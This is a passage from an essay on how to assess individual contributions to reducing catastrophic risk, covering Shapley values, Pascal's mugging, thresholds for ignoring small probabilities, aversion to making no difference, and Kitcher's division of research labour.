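Shapley values depend on who is listed as a contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people whose government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the rate to 35% but would have no effect without the government's programme. If the government is counted as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each, even though its work and spending are the same.

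The effect can be even larger in the running example. A newcomer to the group of 1,000 has a Shapley value of 9.99 per million if the others count as individuals. If the 1,000 count as a single organisation, there are only two contributors. On the logarithmic curve, the newcomer adds nothing when counted first and 1.4 per million when counted second, so their Shapley value is the average, about 0.7 per million. Their marginal contribution is 1.4 per million either way.

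Sempere concludes that every rule for assigning credit is unsatisfactory in some way. Only the Shapley value meets the four conditions, and it changes when an organisation's members are counted separately. No rule can therefore meet all four conditions and also be unaffected by such splits.

It is also unclear which causes should share the credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person $100 to deliver a life-saving medicine with paying a robot $100 to do the same. If people share credit only with other people, the donor is credited with saving half a life in the first case and a whole life in the second. This difference would be a strange reason to choose the robot, though the convention may be acceptable for assigning credit.

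### Decisions, rewards and track records

The philosopher Leif Wenar has criticised MacAskill for suggesting that a donor who pays for a mosquito net saves a child's life. Wenar argues that the people who developed the nets also made a difference, as did the mother who trusted the aid workers and used the net. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that the donor can count the whole life, because the child would have died without the donation. As one reader observed, Wenar was asking who deserves credit, while the reply was about how to decide where to give. A donor can count the whole life when making that decision and still owe most of the credit to others.

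The right measure for decisions is the expected counterfactual contribution, including any effect on what other people do. Someone choosing whether to join the group of 1,000 should start from 1.4 per million and adjust it for replacement, ability and possible harm.

The Shapley value has clear advantages for dividing rewards after the event. A funder with a fixed sum to pay for a past reduction in risk can't pay both vaccine makers for the full reduction. If either of two teams could have succeeded alone, paying for marginal contributions would leave both with nothing, although one of them had to do the work. The Shapley value divides exactly the sum available, and nobody can get a larger share by arranging to finish last. It has a drawback if the funder announces the rule in advance, because people who expect an average share of the reward will crowd into a field where they add much less.

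Sempere applies the same division to harm. He imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, when the first release is enough to cause all the harm. None of the ten makes a difference, given what the other nine do, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm.

Parfit considered a similar case in 1984, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot makes the outcome worse, but he held that both people act wrongly because together they kill the man. Parfit later withdrew the appeal to what people do together and relied on the expected effects of each act. If a gunman can't be sure that the other will fire and hit, his own shot raises the chance that the man dies. On this account each can be fully to blame, so their combined responsibility can exceed one death.

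No single measure of credit suits every use of a track record. Shapley values work well for a public account of what several organisations achieved, because they prevent double counting. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets, which attracts another $400,000 from the Gates Foundation that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. By the counterfactual measure, the Against Malaria Foundation contributes $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation $400,000, which together exceed the $1.4 million spent on nets by $200,000. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to $1.4 million.

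Organisations can be compared only if they all use the same measure. If saving a life requires a donor, a charity, a researcher and a publicist, the donor's cost per life is four times as high by the Shapley value as by the counterfactual measure. An organisation that switches to Shapley values while others do not will look worse only because it changed its measure. Even if they all switch, a field whose projects each need a hundred contributors will look far more expensive to a donor than a field whose projects need four.

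A funder judging whether a team chose well should ask how much the team could reasonably have expected to add at the time. If all three vaccine teams in Manheim's example succeed, none of them made a difference in hindsight, and each gets a third of the credit. But when they started, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, if the other two were sure to try. The funder should judge the decision by that chance, which would be the same if the team had failed.

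## Whether a very small contribution may be ignored

A vaccine team with a 12.5% chance of making the difference should clearly take that chance into account. The average member of the group of 1,000 has a chance of only 10 per million, and a newcomer on the logarithmic curve has a chance of 1.4 per million before any corrections. Some philosophers think people should treat sufficiently small chances as zero, whatever is at stake. If chances of a few per million are small enough, the earlier estimates give people with such chances no reason to act.

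### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue two years later. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if he thinks the promise has a one in a trillion chance of being true, the offer is worth a million happy days in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value should pay. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

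Pascal can't easily escape by giving the stranger's promise a probability of zero. On the standard account of learning from evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens, so Pascal would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after several trips to the magical world.

Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugging with existential risk. A man in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the pub's ale is also developing the only vaccine, and it will lose its electricity supply unless someone buys one more pint. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the rest of the story is true, given the plague, at one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. With ten quadrillion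 future lives at stake, buying the man a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity would almost certainly die out early for some other reason, but this only reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still worth the price of a pint. The mugger then points out that every choice Pascal makes, even which supermarket to drive to, slightly changes the chance of extinction.

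When people compare AI safety work to a Pascal's mugging, others often reply that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026) explains why this doesn't answer the objection. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet almost certainly won't change the result. An offer is a mugging because accepting it has only a tiny chance of making the difference, however likely the bad outcome is. Likewise, a person who lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 per million has the same chance of preventing it whether the risk starts at 10% or 90%.

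One reader replied that people who mention the high risk are often discussing what governments should do. A high risk is a better argument there, because a government could plausibly remove much of it. Thornley accepted this and added that an individual's chance isn't negligible either, since the outcome is still open and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is only an impression, but the published estimates of what a career contributes are also far higher than the mugger's numbers. Even the lowest, 0.01 per million, is ten million times the chance that the pint saves humanity.

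### One chance in a million

Gregory Lewis argues that nobody should dismiss a one-in-a-million chance as a Pascal's mugging, because society routinely acts on chances of that size. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and go over their plan for one in a briefing before every take-off. Skipping one briefing would raise the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, but most people admire pilots who never skip one.

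His other examples are voting and asteroid defence. In an election with N voters, one voter's chance of deciding the result is often between 1/N and 10/N. Anyone who ignored chances below one in a million therefore could not vote for the sake of the public good in an election with more than ten million voters. The chance that an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet will hit it this century is between one in a million and one in ten million, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

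Lewis allows that different rules may apply to much smaller chances, such as one in 10⁶⁰. A commenter suggested that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. On this view, astronomers with good data could reasonably act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, while a mugger's probabilities are guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Estimates for AI safety careers fall between these two cases. Lewis would account for weak evidence by lowering the estimate, as Karnofsky does, and then use the lower figure without further adjustment.

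The size of a sacrifice doesn't by itself justify ignoring small chances. One could object that a briefing takes a few minutes, while work on catastrophic risk may take a whole career. Pascal's original wager also required much of a person's life, and one critic of careers in reducing extinction risk thinks that would be too much to ask even if the religion had a 1% chance of being true. But an expected-value calculation already includes the size of the sacrifice. A career of 80,000 hours is about a million times as long as a five-minute briefing, so it should achieve about a million times as much.

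The objection is stronger if it concerns the person's chance of achieving anything at all. Suppose each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, and an engineer's work reduces that chance by 1%. The work has a one in 100 million chance of preventing a crash on any one flight, but over a billion flights it prevents about ten. Safety engineers can therefore be fairly sure that their careers save lives. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so the average member of the group of 1,000 will almost certainly never prevent one. Asteroid defence is a closer parallel than aviation safety, and people do spend whole careers on it.

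Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued that small chances matter when an act can affect many people. He allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death. But few people would call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about an equally small chance of killing a million people. The probability is the same in both cases, so it can't be what makes the first risk negligible. The expected number of deaths is a millionth in the first case and one in the second.

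By the same reasoning, a contribution of one in a million is worth considering because it saves an expected 8,000 people. But if only the probability multiplied by the number of people matters, the mugger can make up for any low probability by naming a large enough number. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument and still wants to refuse the mugger has to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored.

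### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Probability discounting is the rule that people should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century to deal with the St Petersburg game, in which a player's expected winnings are infinite although most players win only a few coins. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the rule, arguing that people who always maximise expected value will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

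Defenders of ignoring very small probabilities have chosen very different thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a man of 56 will die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 will die within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as impossible, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He considers the threshold subjective within reason.

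| Threshold or contribution | Per million |
|---|---|
| Buffon's threshold | 100 |
| Average share in the group of 1,000 | 10 |
| Condorcet's threshold | 6.9 |
| One more person on the logarithmic curve | 1.4 |
| The same person after correction for replacement and harm | 0.28 |
| Monton's threshold | 0.0000000005 |

Under Buffon's threshold, nobody in the running example has a reason to take part. Condorcet's threshold lies between the average share and the marginal contribution, so whether a person has a reason to take part depends on which of the two they use. Under Monton's threshold, every contribution in the table counts, but so does Balfour's pint, which has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity. A threshold of one in a trillion would exclude the pint and still include all the published career estimates. A person who adopts it can refuse the muggers without ignoring catastrophic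 risk, but the theory gives no reason to prefer it to Buffon's.

The rule also needs a more careful statement. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a player wins a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number *N*. If *N* is 20,000, the average prize is about $10,000, and only one outcome in 20,002 loses money. The game is obviously worth playing, but every outcome has a probability below Buffon's threshold, so the rule as stated would have the player ignore all of them.

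Kosonen finds a similar difficulty with the argument that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to matter, because the result depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is far above any of these thresholds, but the chance of extinction by asteroid between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon is far below them. A different version of the rule avoids this problem by ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes. Extinction would probably still count, because there is a fair chance of a worse future and a fair chance of a better one.

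### The No Difference Argument

A more serious challenge is what Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument. It grants that the catastrophe is likely enough to matter, but holds that each person should ignore the tiny chance of affecting it. Her example is a $10,000 donation to AI safety, which she compares with doing nothing:

| | Catastrophe either way | Donation makes the difference | No catastrophe either way |
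|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| **Donate** | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| **Do nothing** | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The donation changes the outcome only in the middle column. If the donor's threshold is higher than 1 in 10 billion, she ignores that column, and the donation looks no better than doing nothing. Giving the same money to a malaria charity is sure to save about two lives, so she should do that instead. For the average member of the group of 1,000, the three probabilities would be 9%, 0.001% and 90.999%, and Buffon would ignore the middle one.

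Kosonen objects that the result depends on how the donor divides the possible states of the world. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and she sees no good reason to treat them as one state in this table. Dividing states as finely as possible would make all their probabilities negligible. The least arbitrary alternative is to group states by the value of their outcomes, but catastrophes that happen at different times or in different ways would probably differ in value. Someone with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe might then divide that chance into 1,000 equally likely cases of slightly different value. Each case would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so under Buffon's threshold this person would ignore a 1% chance of saving the world.

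Grouping states by value can also make a worse plan look better. Suppose humanity will survive for one billion years on Earth, and two space programmes with the same small cost could extend that time. The table shows how long humanity survives, in billions of years, before subtracting the cost.

| | Event A (3%) | Event B (1%) | Event C (1%) | Event D (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programme 1** | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
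| **Programme 2** | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better than programme 2 if event B happens and equally good otherwise. But suppose someone ignores probabilities of 2% or less and compares each programme with doing nothing. For programme 1, events B and C both lead to five billion years, so they form one state with a probability of 2%, which this person ignores. The expected future is then about 1.03 billion years. For programme 2, only event C leads to five billion years, so events A and B form a state with a probability of 4%, which this person takes into account. The expected future is then about 1.04 billion years, so this person chooses programme 2, even though it is worse.

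Comparing the options directly with each other causes a different problem, because the resulting preferences can be circular. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and a donor ignores chances below 2%. One project would lower the risk to 3%. A second would lower it to 4% and also save one life, and a malaria charity would save two lives. The donor prefers the first project to the charity, because a difference of two percentage points counts. She prefers the charity to the second project, because a difference of one point doesn't count and two lives are better than one. But she also prefers the second project to the first, because they differ by only one point and the second saves a life.

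Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that people who discount will act differently depending on how someone describes the world, and that they become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold. With Buffon's threshold, someone choosing between careers that would contribute 10 and 0.1 per million would have no reason to prefer the first. Kosonen's version of discounting uses the ignored states to break ties, but that helps only if the careers are otherwise exactly equal, so a slightly higher salary in the second would be enough to favor it.

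### The asteroid

The No Difference Argument might survive if its defenders found a better way of dividing states, so Kosonen gives a second reply that doesn't depend on how states are divided. In the example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless something stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them are launched, one will very probably succeed. Each launch has a small cost.

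For example, suppose 100,000 systems each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If they all launch, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. An operator's launch makes the difference with a probability of 50 per million if nobody else launches, and about 0.34 per million if everybody else does. Both figures are below Buffon's threshold, so operators who use it won't launch, whatever they expect the others to do. The asteroid then destroys a planet they could almost certainly have saved. If they instead used Condorcet's threshold and decided one after another, they would stop after about 39,600 launches, leaving a 14% chance of disaster.

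This is an Each-We Dilemma, Parfit's term for a case in which each person does better by a theory's standard, yet together they do worse by it. The operators are all impartial and want the same thing, unlike people in a prisoner's dilemma, whose selfish aims cause the trouble. Operators who maximised expected value would avoid this problem because each would launch, since even the last launch saves about 2,700 lives in expectation.

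People who discount therefore need some way to take others into account. Kosonen suggests that they consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She offers two readings of this rule. On the first, people lower their threshold until such dilemmas no longer arise. The operators would have to lower theirs below 0.34 per million, and presumably use the lower threshold for other decisions too. On the second, they consider everyone's choices together, and if the total chance is above the threshold, nobody discounts. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith already say something similar about a single person who repeatedly takes a small risk. On Lewis's rough figures, stepping into the road once without looking has an 8 in a million chance of causing injury, which Buffon would ignore. Someone who did so every day for 80 years would have about a 20% chance of injury.

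In the running example, the group lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is above every threshold in the table. Kosonen conservatively assumes that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk by only 1 in 100,000, or 10 per million. That exceeds Condorcet's threshold but is a tenth of Buffon's, so if Buffon were right, even the group would have to ignore it. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 5% instead of the 0.1% she assumes, the same money would lower it by 500 per million, which exceeds both thresholds.

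Considering the group doesn't help the mugger, because the victims' chances all depend on whether he has magic powers. If a million people each have a one in a quadrillion chance of receiving what he promised, the chance that any of them will receive it is still one in a quadrillion. If their chances were independent, it would be about one in a billion.

Small chances can add up even when they aren't independent. If 1,000 workers each turn a different ten black balls white, someone can draw at most one of those balls, so the workers' chances add up exactly. The remedy fails only if the chances all depend on the same unlikely condition. If 1,000 people follow a research approach that has a one in a billion chance of being sound, their combined chance of success can't exceed one in a billion.

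### Choosing for oneself or for the group

The remedy still needs a justification, since each person controls only one act. Some philosophers hold that groups have reasons to make things better, and that their members have reasons to do their part. Nefsky suggests that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided it is still open whether the result will occur and whether enough people will act. Either idea could give an operator a reason to launch, though Kosonen isn't sure that Nefsky would apply hers to this case. Neither idea provides a way to measure how strong the reason is, which someone choosing between two careers needs to know.

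Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them. A rule of launching at asteroids would have much better results than a rule of ignoring small chances.

According to evidential decision theory, the best act is the one with the best expected outcome given that one chooses it, even if the act doesn't cause that outcome. An operator who knows that 2,000 others reason exactly as she does can expect them to launch if she does, and together they would have about a 10% chance of a hit. This justification for launching doesn't apply if her choice is only weak evidence of what the others will do.

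A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an account of Kosonen's argument, thinks that none of this gives a consequentialist a reason to care about the group's chance, because people choose among the options they have, and "everyone launches" isn't one of them. The commenter adds that rules that would work well if everyone followed them may do harm when nobody else does. The commenter finds evidential decision theory more promising, but doubts that people's choices are similar enough to matter unless the universe contains a vast number of similar agents elsewhere.

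Kosonen acknowledges other difficulties. The rule has to specify who belongs to the group, and if it leaves anyone out, a new dilemma can arise between them and the group. Suppose a thousand planets each face their own asteroid and each have one weak defence system. If each planet considers only itself, nobody launches, although if they all did, they would probably save at least one planet. If distant planets do count, what people on Earth should do depends on choices that don't affect them. It is also unclear whether the rule applies when other people face the same choice but are not going to act.

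She doesn't need to settle these questions. If the remedy works, people should not ignore their contributions to a group whose combined chance is large enough. If it doesn't, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas, and she regards that as a reason to reject discounting. The commenter would reply that such dilemmas are no objection, because nobody chooses for everyone. But the operators' failure is worse than an ordinary failure to coordinate. Ana and Ben could both choose their separate projects if each wrongly expected the other to stay away, and they could correct that mistake by talking. Operators who use Buffon's threshold would let the asteroid hit even if they had discussed it and knew exactly what the others would do.

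The remedy is only a rule for when to stop treating small chances as zero. It doesn't make anyone's contribution larger, so a newcomer to the group of 1,000 should still use 1.4 per million.

### Aversion to making no difference

Even people who give weight to small chances may dislike being nearly certain that their work will change nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that spending it on reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but that it has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. She prefers a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good, and says this is because she is averse to risk.

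Someone is risk averse about a quantity if they prefer a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Evie is risk averse about the difference she makes. Someone who is risk averse about how well the world goes might instead want to spend more on preventing catastrophes, though Greaves and colleagues say this kind of risk aversion can also favor spending less.

They show that Evie's kind of aversion can lead two people to a result that is certain to be worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does some harm, say the equivalent of half a life. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. The totals are as follows.

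| Lives saved | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo chooses safe** | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| **Renzo chooses risky** | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

To represent their aversion, suppose each man values an outcome by the square root of the number of lives he saves himself. The safe project is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, and the risky one is worth ½ × √4, or 1. Each man chooses the safe project whatever the other does, and together they save three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four.

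Greaves and colleagues prove that this can't happen to people who maximise expected value and share the same values and probabilities. Such people agree on the expected value of every combination of choices. If they are all following the best combination, none of them can improve the result by acting differently, so that combination is stable. They may still fail to reach it because they misjudge one another, as Ana and Ben could. Rio and Renzo don't misjudge anything, so the problem must be their preferences.

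The same aversion can mislead a person acting alone. In another of the paper's examples, the value of the world depends on a coin toss:

| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 10 | 0 |
| **Option A** | 20 | 10 |
| **Option B** | 10 | 30 |

Option A gives equal chances of 10 and 20, and option B gives equal chances of 10 and 30, so B is clearly better. But compared with doing nothing, A always adds 10, while B adds either nothing or 30. On the square-root scale, A is worth 3.16 and B is worth 2.74, so someone averse to making no difference would choose A, even though it is worse for the world.

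A similar problem arises for people who dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Two people each choose an urn, and someone draws one ball from each. One person bets on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. Each person may prefer the first urn because its odds are known. But if both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they would certainly save more lives if both chose the second urn than if both chose the first. People who avoid work on catastrophic risk because nobody knows the odds may be making the same mistake.

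The risks in the running example don't cancel out as Rio and Renzo's do. If all 1,000 people work to prevent the catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that they save nobody. Suppose that each of them could instead save 100 lives for certain. On the square-root scale, a sure 100 lives is worth 10 to each person, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion is worth only 0.9, so each would choose the 100 lives. If the group valued its joint result on the same scale, a sure 100,000 lives would be worth 316 and a 1% chance of saving eight billion would be worth 894. They would therefore want the group to work on the catastrophe, while each of them would prefer to save the 100 lives. The safe choice saves more people 99% of the time, so unlike Rio and Renzo, they would not be certain to regret it.

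Greaves and colleagues note that a group can avoid such conflicts if its members are averse to risk only in the difference they make together. They doubt there is a good reason to consider only one group's difference rather than everybody's, and they think this reasoning probably leads back to caring about how well the world goes.

*Better difference-making views*, a later reply, proposes ways to revise the aversion instead. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 30. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 to both the worse and the better outcome, while B adds 10 to the worse and 20 to the better, so the person rightly prefers B. Some of these revised views could favour risky work on catastrophes even more than maximising expected value does.

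People might also defend Evie's choice by appealing to meaning in life. Saving children from malaria would be a significant achievement, whereas she would have made her sacrifice for nothing if her money changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains why many donors feel as she does. They reply that such donors usually hope to find meaning in helping others, so it makes little sense for them to choose what they believe is worse for others just to be surer of having helped.

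## Why a joint effort needs people on unlikely lines of work

People who want to be fairly sure they helped will avoid work that will probably fail. But a group trying to solve a problem may need some members to do such work, because once many people are pursuing the most promising approach, one more person adds very little.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a fable about chemists seeking the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it.

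None of the chemists is selfish, and they all agree about the odds. Each has picked the method with the better prospects, so nobody has tried the other. Kitcher distinguishes between the way people divide themselves among methods when each chooses like this and the division that gives the community its best chance of success.

Kitcher's historical examples include Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable. He takes the same view of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had given it up. Priestley was wrong, but chemists lost little by letting a few people keep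 trying to make the theory work.

One might reply that people can believe the leading theory and still work on its rival. Kitcher objects that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false. That person finds a reason when they consider what everyone else is working on.

### A hundred people and two approaches

Suppose that a problem has two possible approaches, of which at most one can work. Approach A can work with probability 50% and approach B with probability 10%. Each researcher on a workable approach independently succeeds 5% of the time. If *n* people choose A and *m* choose B, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

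0.5(1 − 0.95^*n*) + 0.1(1 − 0.95^*m*).

A researcher working alone should choose A, which has a 2.5% chance of success, over B, which has a 0.5% chance. But each person who joins A adds 5% less than the one before. The 32nd adds 0.51 percentage points, and the 33rd would add 0.48. The first person on B adds 0.5, so the 33rd person should start B.

Kitcher gives a formula for the best split when the chance of success with *n* people on a method is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to more people. If *N* people are available, the number who should work on the likelier method is

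*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*.

In the example, *k* is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051, and the formula gives 65.7 people on A. The best split of 100 people is then 66 on A and 34 on B, which succeeds 56.6% of the time. If all 100 choose A, they succeed 49.7% of the time, and adding more people to A could never raise that above 50%. If a solution would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, the better split lowers the risk by an extra 1,370 in a million.

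There is a 92% chance that none of the 34 people on B finds a solution, mostly because there is a 90% chance that their approach can't work at all. Still, moving any of them to A would make the group slightly less likely to succeed, because the last person on B adds 0.092 percentage points to its chance of success and the last person on A adds 0.089. These figures are so close that anyone with noticeably more talent for one approach should choose that one.

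The group also loses little if B turns out to be impossible. The 66 people on A would still succeed 48.3% of the time, 1.4 percentage points less often than if all 100 had worked on A. Nobody needs to assign the members, either. If each of them rolled a die and chose B on a one or a two, the group would succeed 56.5% of the time.

### Why individuals avoid unlikely work

Kitcher points out that if everyone in the group aims to be among the people whose method finds the answer, they will all choose A, even if they know how many others have already chosen it. The group then does worse, much as in Parfit's Each-We Dilemmas. People who only want the problem to be solved, by whatever method, have a reason to choose B, but they may still hesitate because of what they would have to give up.

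The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will usually not contribute to a benefit they all share unless something compels them or they receive a private reward. Each would rather free-ride on the others. Campbell and Torpman (2024) note in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* that the prisoner's dilemma shows that everyone can end up worse off in this way.

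Suppose that all 100 researchers are on A and one of them moves to B. The move raises the group's chance of success by 0.48 percentage points, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 97 per million and saves about 775,000 expected lives out of eight billion. The researcher's own risk of dying also falls by 97 per million. A researcher who would pay $10 to cut that risk by one in a million would value the reduction at $970. If the move lowered their lifetime earnings by more than that, it would leave them personally worse off, however much it benefited everyone else.

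Failure can cost a researcher far more than $970, because employers and funders look for results. It can also hurt the group if a researcher who would have done useful work later has to leave the field. According to *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), scientists avoid most opportunities for high-risk, high-impact work, although they take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. The most cited articles, and those by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, use risky strategies more often than other articles. That doesn't mean the average scientist benefits from taking risks, since people who took the same risks and failed are not among the prize winners.

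Caution can spread even if nobody chooses it to advance their career. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which laboratories that earn more credit pass on their way of working. Risk-taking spread more often when its successes earned more credit, and otherwise conservative work tended to take over. Larger rewards for risky successes would therefore encourage risk-taking through both selection and individual incentives. But the people giving those rewards must judge which successes were risky, and a discovery that once seemed hopeless can look obvious afterwards.

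### Credit for being first

Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of distributing researchers among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. He thinks it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first, as it would in the example.

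If everyone who found a solution received the same credit, first or not, each researcher would have a 2.5% chance of credit on A and a 0.5% chance on B. These chances would stay the same however many people worked on A, so nobody would choose B. When only the first solver gets credit, each person's chance on A falls as more people work on it, and eventually B offers a better chance of credit.

Kitcher had already described how "ruthless egoists" who want only a prize might divide the work better than his high-minded chemists. He assumes that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a person's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all 100 researchers are on A, each has a 0.497% chance of the prize, so one of them moves to B for a 0.5% chance. Each of the 99 left on A then has a 0.502% chance, and a second person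 moving to B would have only 0.488%, so no one else moves. With this division, the group succeeds 50.2% of the time, barely more than the 49.7% if everyone had chosen A.

The prize-seekers do badly because they compare average shares instead of marginal contributions. In larger groups this matters less:

| People | Best split (A–B) | Chance of success | Prize-seekers' split (A–B) | Chance of success | Chance if all choose A |
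|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20–0 | 32.1% | 20–0 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| 50 | 41–9 | 47.6% | 50–0 | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 66–34 | 56.6% | 99–1 | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| 200 | 116–84 | 59.7% | 175–25 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

Kitcher's own result is more favourable. He finds that prize-seekers divide themselves between two methods roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects, which here would put 83 people on A and 17 on B. But his result requires even the smaller team to be so large that adding people would barely raise its chance of success, and 17 people on B have only a 58% chance of solving the problem if B can work. With 1,000 researchers, his result holds, and both methods get nearly all the effort they can use.

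A sponsor could correct the split among 100 prize-seekers by offering about three times as much for a solution through approach B as for one through approach A. But the sponsor would have to know each approach's odds of success to set that figure.

Prizes work less well if an approach needs several people to make much progress. Kitcher also considers an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve little. Suppose ten people are enough to take either approach as far as it can go. On his curve, the first person to move from A to B has a 0.28% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying, so nobody moves alone. If five people move together, each has a 1% chance, and the group's chance of success rises from 50% to 55%. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move a whole team at once may help a field explore.

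These results depend on what researchers know. Kitcher assumes that they know how many people are using each method and how likely that method is to succeed, which he defends as an idealisation of the rough judgements they already make. Muldoon and Weisberg (*Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, 2011) argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions are unrealistic. When they relaxed these assumptions in simulations, the results did not hold, and under some conditions they reversed. Strevens (*Herding and the quest for credit*, 2013) examines several ways in which the priority rule can leave far too many researchers on one programme.

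A race to be first also discourages people from checking the winner's work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule assumes published findings can be replicated, though evidence about scientific practice gives reason to doubt this. In Kitcher's model everyone can recognise a correct answer, but someone who claims to have made a dangerous technology safe may be wrong without anyone noticing until it fails. A group working on such a problem therefore needs people to repeat and test results, and the priority rule gives them almost no credit for doing so.

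### Research without a single answer

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, think that in most research each finding leads to others. Finding the structure of a molecule is an exception, because repeating the work is of little use once chemists know the answer. They model a research topic as a landscape. Each position is a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory, and its height represents how important its findings would be. Scientists start at random points on the flat parts and discover the hills by exploring or by watching one another.

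In their simulations, "followers", who are drawn towards what others have found, did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. "Mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, did far better than either group. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

The simulations support spreading researchers across different lines of work even when there is no single prize. But they assume that everyone working on a topic judges the importance of a finding in nearly the same way. In a real field, someone who explores an unfamiliar area may find something valuable and fail to convince anyone of its value.

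### Funders who accept many failures

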